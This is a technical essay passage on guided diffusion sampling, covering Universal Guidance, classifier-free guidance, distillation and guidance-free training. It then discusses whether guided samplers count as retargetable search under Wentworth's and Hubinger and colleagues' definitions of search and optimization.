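Guidance towards a return also works better on some tasks than others. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025), Decision Diffuser, which uses CFG with the desired return as its label, averages 81.8 on locomotion and 65.8 on simulated kitchen tasks but only 3.0 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. A method that uses diffusion to choose single actions averages 80.5 on AntMaze. The same study, which trained more than 6,000 models, found that sampling plans without guidance and then selecting the best one could outperform guided sampling.

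Generating several plans and selecting the best one requires only a function that rates finished plans. This makes the objective easier to swap than a guidance term, which requires a gradient at each noise level. But selection is limited to plans the base model generates, and it may take many samples to get a good one.

Stambaugh and Rao (2026) report that their planner, Mixed-Density Diffuser, beats the previous best framework on maze, kitchen and AntMaze tasks. It can plan some parts of a trajectory at finer time steps than others. This ability comes from changing the planner's base model, not its objective, so the result fits the evidence that reliability depends heavily on the base model.

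### One image model, several targets

In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with images. They kept the diffusion model fixed and changed the network that evaluates the picture. The evaluating networks were off-the-shelf and trained on clean images, so the method applies them to the predicted finished sample. It then differentiates the loss through the diffusion network with respect to the noisy sample, much as DPS does. Bansal and colleagues call this forward guidance.

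Forward guidance sometimes kept the image realistic but missed the target. For such cases they add backward guidance, which changes the predicted finished sample directly. It takes several gradient steps to find a change Δ that lowers the loss, then adjusts the noise prediction to match:

guided ε̂ = ε̂ − √(a_t / (1 − a_t)) · Δ

These gradient steps don't pass through the diffusion network, so each takes less computation than a forward one.

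Even so, many images had artefacts, and lowering the guidance strength did not always help. For complex targets, sometimes no strength gave both a realistic image and a good match. The sampler therefore adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step at the same noise level, k times in all. This gives it more chances to find an image that meets both requirements.

With Stable Diffusion as the base model, forward guidance was enough for all the targets below. The strength in the table is multiplied by √(1 − a_t) at each step.

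| Target | Evaluating network | Strength | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | CLIP, which compares images with text | 10 | 8 |
| Outline of an object | Segmentation network | 400 | 10 |
| A person's face | Face-recognition network | 20,000 | 2 |
| Positions of objects | Object detector | 100 | 3 |
| Style of a reference image | CLIP | 6 | 6 |

For the text target, Bansal and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt, so the text acted only through CLIP. For the other targets, they used an ordinary prompt alongside the target. For example, a prompt could specify a dog's breed and surroundings while the segmentation network enforced its outline.

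The guidance strengths differ partly because the losses have different units, but Bansal and colleagues still say that each guidance network needs its own sampling settings for the best results. Replacing the target requires tuning but no retraining, and the repeated steps slow sampling.

The experiments also used an unconditional model trained on ImageNet. With the object detector, forward guidance alone produced realistic images with the wrong objects or positions, and adding backward guidance corrected both. Another test combined three targets: a partly masked image to complete, the missing object's class, and its outline.

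These experiments are strong evidence that the objective can be replaced, because the diffusion model's weights never changed. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because the results are example images without success rates. The base model can change as well. *RectifID* (2024) used the same segmentation and style objectives with a rectified flow, a related model that moves noise to data along nearly straight paths. The method needed no extra tuning for these objectives, though the results are again example images.

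### The objective is independent, but its guidance term is not

In these experiments, the user swaps a function of finished images, and the sampler computes a new guidance term from that function and the base model. Exact guidance must also depend on the base model, because the h-function averages the target weight over the finished samples that the base model could still produce.

In the one-number example, take the weight W(x_0) = exp(−(x_0 − 2)²/4), which favours finished samples near 2. This is the same weight as for the label 1, up to a constant. Suppose that one base model generates N(0, 2) and another generates N(6, 2). For a noisy sample at 3, the exact guidance terms are:

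| Noise variance v | Base model N(0, 2) | Base model N(6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.073 | −0.173 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At v = 9, the two terms have opposite signs, although the objective and the noisy sample are the same. The finished samples compatible with that noisy sample average 0.55 under the first base model and 5.45 under the second, so they have to move up to reach 2 in the first case and down in the second. The terms agree once the noise is gone, because there is then only one compatible finished sample.

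The term also changes with the noise level, so a network that outputs it for a given step number works only with the noise schedule used in its training. A base model with another schedule has a different noise level at the same step. Replacing the base model may therefore require retraining a noise-aware classifier or a return predictor, even if the objective is unchanged. Universal Guidance avoids this retraining because it recomputes its approximate term through whatever base model is in use.

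Diffuser and Universal Guidance combine objectives by adding their gradients, which is the same as multiplying their h-functions. But the exact h-function for the combined objective is the average of the product of the weights, which can differ from the product of their averages. For example, suppose half of the finished samples compatible with the noisy sample meet only the first target and the other half meet only the second. Each h-function is then 0.5 and their product is 0.25, but the probability of meeting both targets is zero. Adding the gradients is exact if the weights are independent given the noisy sample.

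Exact reweighting can make rare samples common, but it can't produce samples that have zero probability under the base model. The target distribution is p(x_0) · W(x_0) / Z, where W might be 1 for samples that meet the target and 0 for the rest. If the base model gives zero probability to every sample that meets the target, then Z = 0 and the target distribution doesn't exist. If one sample in a million meets it, the target distribution exists, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats. An approximate h-function then has to identify promising noisy samples very accurately.

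In practice, guided samplers can leave the base distribution because their guidance terms are approximate or too large. Bansal and colleagues tested this with prompts that they expected to lie outside the ImageNet model's distribution, such as unrealistic art styles and objects that belong to none of its classes, and judged the resulting images to be good. We can't tell from the images whether the base model already gave them a small probability or the guidance pushed samples outside its distribution. Bansal and colleagues also warn that a large guidance strength can move an image away from realistic ones faster than the denoising steps can bring it back.

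### In CFG, the label belongs to the network

In CFG, a user can swap the target only for another label the network has learned, and a new kind of label requires more training. The conditional and unconditional scores come from the same weights, so that training also changes the unconditional score unless a frozen copy of the original network supplies it.

This is less restrictive with text prompts, which can combine familiar words in new ways. Users can change the prompt freely, but the results are not always reliable. Even with CFG, the two models that Sergievskii and colleagues tested fell well short of a perfect score on GenEval.

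Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments also directly test whether the base model can be separated from the label's influence. In theory, guiding an unconditional model with weight w + 1 is equivalent to guiding a conditional one with weight w, so conditioning the base model on the label should work as well as adding one to the guidance weight. In their experiments, conditioning the base model worked much better. Ho and Salimans find it interesting that the best results came from guiding a model that already receives the label, and they use the same arrangement.

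When the base model is also conditioned on a label, swapping the target means changing both that label and the classifier's. If the base model receives the label "corgi" and a user changes only the classifier's label to "teapot", then with exact networks and a gradient scale of 1, the sampler would aim for corgi pictures reweighted by their probability of also being teapot pictures. To get an ordinary teapot, the user has to change the base model's label too. With an unconditional base model, the objective can be swapped by changing the classifier's target alone, but that version gave poorer images.

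### Guidance trained into the weights

Several methods remove CFG's second evaluation by training a network to output the guided prediction directly. The sampler then evaluates the network once per step, with no separate guidance term to remove or replace.

Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, first train a student network to match a trained CFG model's combined prediction, (1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional, at randomly chosen noise levels and guidance strengths w. The student receives w as an input, so one network covers a range of strengths. Its weights start as a copy of the conditional model's, except for the new parts that process w.

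Next, a new student learns to reproduce two DDIM steps of the previous model in one step, and this halving repeats until only a few steps remain. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels with w = 0.3, eight steps gave an FID of 2.05, compared with 2.36 for the original model. The original used 1,024 steps with two evaluations each, so the eight-step student needed 256 times fewer evaluations. A single step gave a worse FID of 14.85. Under stronger guidance (w = 4), the eight-step student matched the original less closely, with an FID of 26.62 compared with 23.94.

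For Stable Diffusion, learning the combined prediction took only 3,000 training updates. Most stages of step reduction took 2,000 updates each, but the stages for four, two and one steps took 20,000 each. At w = 8 with two steps, the distilled model had an FID of 37.3, while the original model with a fast sampler called DPM++ had 98.8. With eight steps, the original model was slightly better, at 25.6 against 26.9, but it still needed both the conditional and the unconditional prediction.

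Distillation needs a finished CFG model. Guidance-free training (GFT), by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, can start from random weights. The difficulty is that no data set follows the guided distribution, so a network can't learn the guided prediction from examples in the usual way. GFT rearranges the CFG formula so that the known quantity stands alone:

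conditional ε̂ = β · guided ε̂ + (1 − β) · unconditional ε̂, with β = 1/γ

The conditional prediction is learnable from ordinary labelled data. Each training update works as follows:

1. Draw a labelled image, a noise level, some noise, and a value of β between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the image and the noise, and replace the label with the null label 10% of the time.
3. Run the network with the label and β to get its guided prediction.
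4. Run it with the null label and β = 1 to get its unconditional prediction, and treat this as a constant.
5. Combine the two by the formula above, and adjust the weights behind the guided prediction to lower the squared error between the combination and the true noise.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and network capacity, the result is exactly the CFG prediction. The Gaussian example is consistent with this. At x = 3, v = 9, label 1 and γ = 3, the guided score is −0.055 and the unconditional score is −0.273. One third of the guided score plus two thirds of the unconditional score is −0.2, the correct conditional score.

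Each training update takes about 19% longer than in ordinary CFG training and needs almost no extra memory. Adapting an existing model takes 1–5% of its original training epochs. For the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2, one epoch lowered the FID without guidance from 9.34 to 2.22, and three epochs lowered it to 2.05, slightly better than the 2.11 with CFG.

Model guidance, from *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, changes the training target instead. In place of the true noise ε, the network learns to predict

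ε + w · (conditional ε̂ − unconditional ε̂)

where a slowly updated copy of the network supplies both predictions. The copy's conditional prediction already contains some guidance, so the effect builds up during training. If the network reaches the prediction that reproduces itself, its distance from the unconditional prediction is 1/(1 − w) times that of the plain conditional one. For w below 1, this is guidance with γ = 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 gives γ = 2.

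Each training update requires computing the copy's predictions in addition to the ordinary training step, but the paper reports that quality improves at least 6.5 times as fast as with a plain diffusion model. The method can fix the guidance strength, adjust it automatically during training, or give it to the network as an input.

The table below lists FIDs on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, except for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Chen and colleagues tested on captions from another data set. The distillation results are also theirs. The two papers give slightly different figures for the same original DiT-XL/2 model.

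| Model and method | No guidance | CFG | Guidance in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, distillation | 9.34 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| DiT-XL/2, adapted with GFT | 9.34 | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| DiT-B/2, GFT from the start | 44.8 | 9.72 | 9.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, distillation | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adapted with GFT | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.10 |
| DiT-XL/2, model guidance | 9.62 | 2.27 | 2.03 |
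| SiT-XL/2, model guidance | 8.61 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

All these methods come close to CFG or beat it with half the evaluations per step. DiT-XL/2 also reached a recall of 0.66 with model guidance, compared with 0.57 with CFG, at almost the same precision, so model guidance does not simply reproduce the CFG samples. By contrast, *SCALE* (2026) points out that distillation and GFT still target the distribution that CFG induces. They can therefore inherit its distortions as well as its benefits.

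The user of such a network can still change the label, and often the strength, but training has fixed how the label affects the output. If the network accepts different strengths, the user can recover part of the separation. The CFG prediction changes linearly with γ, so subtracting the network's output at γ = 2 from its output at γ = 3 gives the original guidance term, apart from training errors. This again takes two evaluations and works only for labels the network was trained on. It also fails after Meng and colleagues' step reduction, because each large step combines many small ones and its result no longer changes linearly with γ.

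*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* reports that Black Forest Labs and Stability AI released distilled versions of their image models in 2024 that take the guidance scale as an extra input. Sergievskii and colleagues still used explicit CFG in 2026 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the base version of FLUX.2 [klein].

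## Whether a guided sampler is a retargetable search

Some guided samplers are retargetable because a user can replace the objective without retraining the base model. Whether they are also searches depends on the definition of search. AI safety researchers have defined it both by what a process returns and by what happens inside it.

### Two definitions

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) defines a general-purpose search by its results. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It is retargetable because a user can pass in a different goal. Wentworth's example is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that accepts any start and end point in a network of roads.

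Wentworth wrote this definition because many people pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. He points out that people plan a trip to the grocery store differently. They notice that time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so they first look for a gap in the calendar and then choose a store near wherever they will be. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, A* solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento, and uses estimates of the remaining distance to choose which to work on next, rather than listing complete routes. On this view, we evaluate consequences to check that a search works, but the search need not evaluate them internally.

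The definition also doesn't require a general-purpose search to solve every problem, which would be computationally infeasible, or to gather information, build models or carry out its plans.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. They call a trained model that fits this definition a mesa-optimizer.

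A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A table that lists the best route between every two cities meets Wentworth's definition because it returns a good route for any pair of cities, but it doesn't search for routes. A program that runs gradient descent on one fixed function is an optimizer, but it doesn't meet Wentworth's definition because its goal can't be changed.

### The proposal to retarget the search

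Wentworth's interest in retargetable search comes from a proposal for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he supposes that researchers have excellent tools for reading a network's internals. They would then:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the intended target, such as what the user wants.
2. Find its internal search process.
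3. Set the search process's target to that concept.

The proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept close enough to the human one and contains a search whose target can be changed. If both assumptions hold, the third step removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Choosing the right target remains unsolved, and Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

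Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems that matter will contain such a search. He considers the idea that they will a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also thinks search is inefficient. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating good candidates, and changing the final comparison wouldn't necessarily change much.

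Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to have brute-force search in mind, and that heuristics are part of search. Shah answered that a new goal for A* also requires a new heuristic, and that nobody knows how to produce one for a goal like human values. Wentworth proposed relaxation, a general way to make heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a useful guide for any start and end point.

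Shah and Wentworth then found that they had been imagining different systems. Shah had been thinking of a system that consists entirely of one search for one goal, which training would fill with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth meant a system that repeatedly calls a general search routine on different subproblems, and he wanted to set only the outermost goal. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected real systems to rely more on knowledge tuned to their training and less on search.

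Another commenter illustrated the point about heuristics with the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. But its rules for judging positions predict who will win, so they would be useless for the new goal, and so would its tables of solved endgames.

Guided sampling has the same difficulty because the h-function acts as a heuristic. It estimates how much weight the finished sample will have, given the present noisy one, just as the heuristic in A* estimates how far a partial route is from the destination. A new objective therefore requires a new h-function. Like Stockfish's position evaluation, Diffuser's return predictor was learned for one objective and does not help with another. Evaluating the objective at the expected finished sample is closer to relaxation, because it ignores the spread of possible finished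 samples, much as straight-line distance ignores walls. The estimate is biased, but it allowed Universal Guidance to switch targets without retraining.

### The argument that a guided sampler qualifies

The case for calling a guided sampler a retargetable search rests on four premises:

1. The sampler moves through a space of candidates.
2. The direction it moves in depends on an identifiable term.
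3. Changing that term changes where it ends.
4. The range of usable terms is wide.

At each step the sampler holds a noisy sample and an estimate of the finished one, and it revises both. In classifier guidance, the term that specifies the target is easy to identify, because the target appears only in the classifier's gradient in the formula in *Guidance* (2022). The experiments with Diffuser and Universal Guidance support the other two premises, because one base model produced different results for many kinds of target.

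*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* calls sampling from the reweighted distribution of plans a probabilistic analogue of trajectory optimization, the search for the actions with the highest total reward. Overwriting a plan's start and goal with required states is also a form of reweighting, which puts all the weight on plans that contain those states.

The four premises are not quite enough. A leaf floating down a river also moves through a space of positions, and someone with a large fan could make it land in many different places. But the leaf's motion is not a process that takes a stated goal and finds a way to meet it. Wentworth's definition requires the result to score well on the stated goal, so the argument needs a fifth premise, that the finished samples usually meet the target. This has to be tested for each base model and kind of target, and the evidence is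 mixed. Diffuser reached new goals in mazes with shorter routes but failed on one of the longest.

### Is it searching?

One objection to the premise about candidates is that a single denoising run turns one noisy sample into one finished sample without comparing alternatives.

A guided sampler follows a single point, which doesn't matter under Wentworth's definition because he rejects the idea that search means comparing complete plans. It matters more under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but gradient descent also follows a single point, and most people would call it optimization. A gradient contains information about nearby alternatives. The exact guidance term contains more, because the h-function averages over every finished sample that the current noisy sample could become.

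Suppose one finished sample in a million meets a yes-or-no target. Generating ten samples and keeping the best will produce one that meets it about 0.001% of the time. A sampler with the exact h-function produces one on every run. It does in one run what would otherwise take about a million, so it must have information about the alternatives. With a noise-aware classifier, that information comes from the many finished samples and labels used to train it. Most of the comparison therefore happens before the sampler runs. Someone who thinks a search must compare alternatives while it runs could fairly say that the sampler is using the results of an earlier search.

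Other methods do compare candidates when they are used. *Diffusion Elites* (Perone, 2025) puts a diffusion model inside an evolutionary loop. The loop scores the model's samples, keeps the latents (the model's inputs) that produced the best ones, fits a new Gaussian to them and repeats. It needs no gradient of that score, and Perone describes it as a search on the data manifold, the region where realistic samples lie. This is a search under either definition. But the loop performs the search, using candidates from the diffusion model, so it doesn't show that an ordinary guided run is a search. Shah's remark that generating good candidates is most of the work applies here too.

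The other objection is that the sampler doesn't look for a maximum. Exact guidance makes each finished sample appear in proportion to p · W, its base probability times its target weight. Suppose a base model generates 1,001 plans equally often. One is excellent and has a weight of 100, and the rest have a weight of 1. The exact sampler returns the excellent plan 100 times in 1,100, or about 9% of the time, whereas an optimizer would return it every time.

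The guided sampler's distribution as a whole maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. This is a common reply to the claim that the sampler is not a search, but it doesn't show that the sampler is one. The unguided base model also maximises something, since it has the smallest possible departure from itself, and nobody would call it a search for that reason.

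Wentworth's definition requires a plan that solves the problem or scores well, but not necessarily the best plan. For a yes-or-no target the objection disappears, because W is zero for every sample that fails, so the exact sampler returns only samples that succeed. For graded targets the difference is one of degree. If we cube the weights in the example, the excellent plan appears 99.9% of the time. But multiplying the guidance term by three doesn't cube the weights, so a user can't turn a real sampler into a maximiser just by raising γ.

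### Is it retargetable?

A guided sampler's direction depends on both the guidance term and the base model's score, which reflects tendencies learned from the training data. Diffuser, for example, built towers without any guidance because its demonstrations contained towers.

Wentworth's account of heuristics offers a partial defence. He argues that good heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. For example, knowing where the walls of a maze are helps with every route through it. Much of what a diffusion model learns is similarly general, for example that a robot arm can't pass through a block or that a dog has one head. This knowledge restricts every plan or picture equally and leaves the user free to choose the target.

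But the score combines this knowledge with people's habits. Suppose two routes lead to the same place, and 95% of the recorded trips used the left one. If the user's weight for the right route is ten times as high, the exact sampler takes the right route 0.05 · 10 / (0.05 · 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34% of the time. A* would take it every time, because it doesn't use records of past trips. The diffusion model represents both impossible routes and rarely used ones as low probability, and guidance cannot override only the second kind.

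This complicates a comparison from an online debate about whether machine learning can capture human values. One commenter likened a diffusion planner's generator to its world model and planning ability, and its discriminator, the network that recognises the target, to its steering. A better generator would make plans more realistic, and a better discriminator would help the planner reach specific targets. Giving the discriminator too much weight would produce an unrealistic plan that would fail harmlessly. The commenter thought the real danger was a capable generator paired with a discriminator too weak to tell good plans from bad ones.

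The comparison suits Diffuser fairly well, since it has a separate return predictor. It suits text-to-image models with CFG less well, because they have no separate discriminator and the same network supplies both the realism and the steering. Even Diffuser's generator does more than a world model, which predicts what would happen if the robot took a certain action. The generator also learned which actions the recordings contained, so it already includes some of the steering. I also wouldn't rely on unrealistic plans being harmless, because a planner might execute the first action of a bad plan.

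One objection to the premise about a wide range of targets is that the data limit what a sampler can reach. But every search has limits of this sort. A* can't return a route over a road that isn't on its map, and Wentworth asks only for a fairly broad range. The question is whether a sampler can reach whatever is possible or only what someone happened to record, and the answer can lie in between. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight-line trips, and it could still generate V-shaped trips by joining two lines where they crossed.

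Another participant in the online debate expected severe limits. Guidance keeps images realistic by holding them near the training distribution, which this commenter thought made them more typical but lower in quality. The commenter predicted that a model trained on all images except those with faces would be very hard to guide towards good faces. A third participant argued that diffusion planning is far worse than Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind several game-playing programs, at finding small regions of very high value. Neither gave measurements, but both remarks fit the theory, because guiding towards samples that are rare in the data requires a very accurate h-function.

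The range of targets is narrower for CFG, because the network accepts only the kinds of label it has learned. How wide the range must be for a sampler to count as retargetable is partly a matter of convention. One researcher, in a separate discussion, asked whether a circuit that could switch between three objectives would already count, and suggested that there may be no clear cutoff. A model with a thousand classes is close to that case. A model that accepts any sentence is much easier to call retargetable, at least for targets that people can put into words and that the model learned to follow from its training captions.

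Guided samplers also don't set their own subgoals. Wentworth expects trained systems to develop retargetable search because it can call itself on subproblems, as when planning a route to Seattle begins with finding a route to Sacramento. A guided sampler gets its target from outside and works on the whole sample at once. It is therefore more like the search routine in the system that Wentworth described to Shah than like the whole system, which would also have to choose the routine's targets.

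### Two samplers with the same output

Suppose sampler A adds a classifier's gradient to the output of an unconditional base model at every step, and sampler B is a single network that has learned to output that sum directly. For each of a thousand labels and any initial noise, A and B return identical images.

Based on these results, A and B have the same status under Wentworth's definition. If A is a retargetable search over the thousand labels, so is B, even though B has no identifiable guidance term.

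Whether a system is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how it works internally. A contains a component that computes the label's probability, and the sampler moves in the direction that raises it. If following a gradient counts as searching, A is an optimizer. B's code has no such component, but that doesn't show whether its network does. The network might compute the base score and the classifier's gradient in separate groups of units and add them in its last layer, or it might mix them from the first layer on. Both versions of B would produce the same images.

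An argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Wentworth extends, gives some reason to expect a division inside B. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and one general mechanism takes fewer parameters than many special ones. B could save parameters by computing once what all images have in common and adding a smaller correction for each label. But a compact network need not be neatly divided, and the argument doesn't imply that the correction would be the gradient of any function.

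The verdict on A also changes if it uses CFG instead of a classifier. A then has a separate, explicit guidance term, but its objective remains implicit because no component outputs a label probability or any other score for the sample. A guidance term is therefore not enough to make a sampler an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

We can tell A from B without inspecting the network by changing the target. In the one-number example, suppose again that the noisy sample is at 3, the noise variance is 9 and γ = 3. Both samplers are guided toward label 1, the only label B has learned. The user now wants label −1 instead and has a noise-aware classifier for it. In A, the new classifier replaces the old one. In B, the user can only add the new classifier's gradient, multiplied by γ, to the network's output.

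| Sampler and target | Guided score | Predicted finished sample |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, label 1 | −0.055 | 2.5 |
| A, classifier replaced by one for label −1 | −0.655 | −2.9 |
| B, gradient for label −1 added | −0.436 | −0.9 |

B moves towards the new target but falls well short of A, because its weights still steer samples towards label 1. B can take on an additional objective, but retargeting also requires dropping the old one, which B can't do. This depends on how B was trained. A network from guidance-free training can also make an unconditional prediction when given the null label. A user could add the new gradient to that prediction and match A exactly.

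Defenders of a purely behavioural definition could accept this test, since a response to a new target is also behaviour. They would then have to say which changes give the system a new goal and which build a different system. A different label is clearly an input to both samplers. A different classifier looks like an input to A, because A has a place for one, while retraining B looks like a modification. Changing one number inside B that happens to switch its target would be harder to classify.

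Other interventions can help tell the samplers apart. Doubling γ in A doubles the guidance term, but B can match the change only if it learned to take the guidance strength as an input. A user can also give A a different base model and keep the objective, though the classifier may need retraining for the new noise levels. B would have to learn the combined prediction again. The samplers differ most if B has also learned to produce the image in one step. B then no longer moves through a series of candidates, so little in its operation resembles a search, although its results for the thousand labels are unchanged.

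None of these tests shows whether B has a hidden division between base model and objective. To find out, researchers would have to look for a single edit to the network that turns its guided predictions into unconditional ones for all thousand labels. If they found one, B would contain a removable guidance part, and they could try to put another target in its place. Wentworth's proposal needs such a part, and Shah doubts that trained systems will have one.
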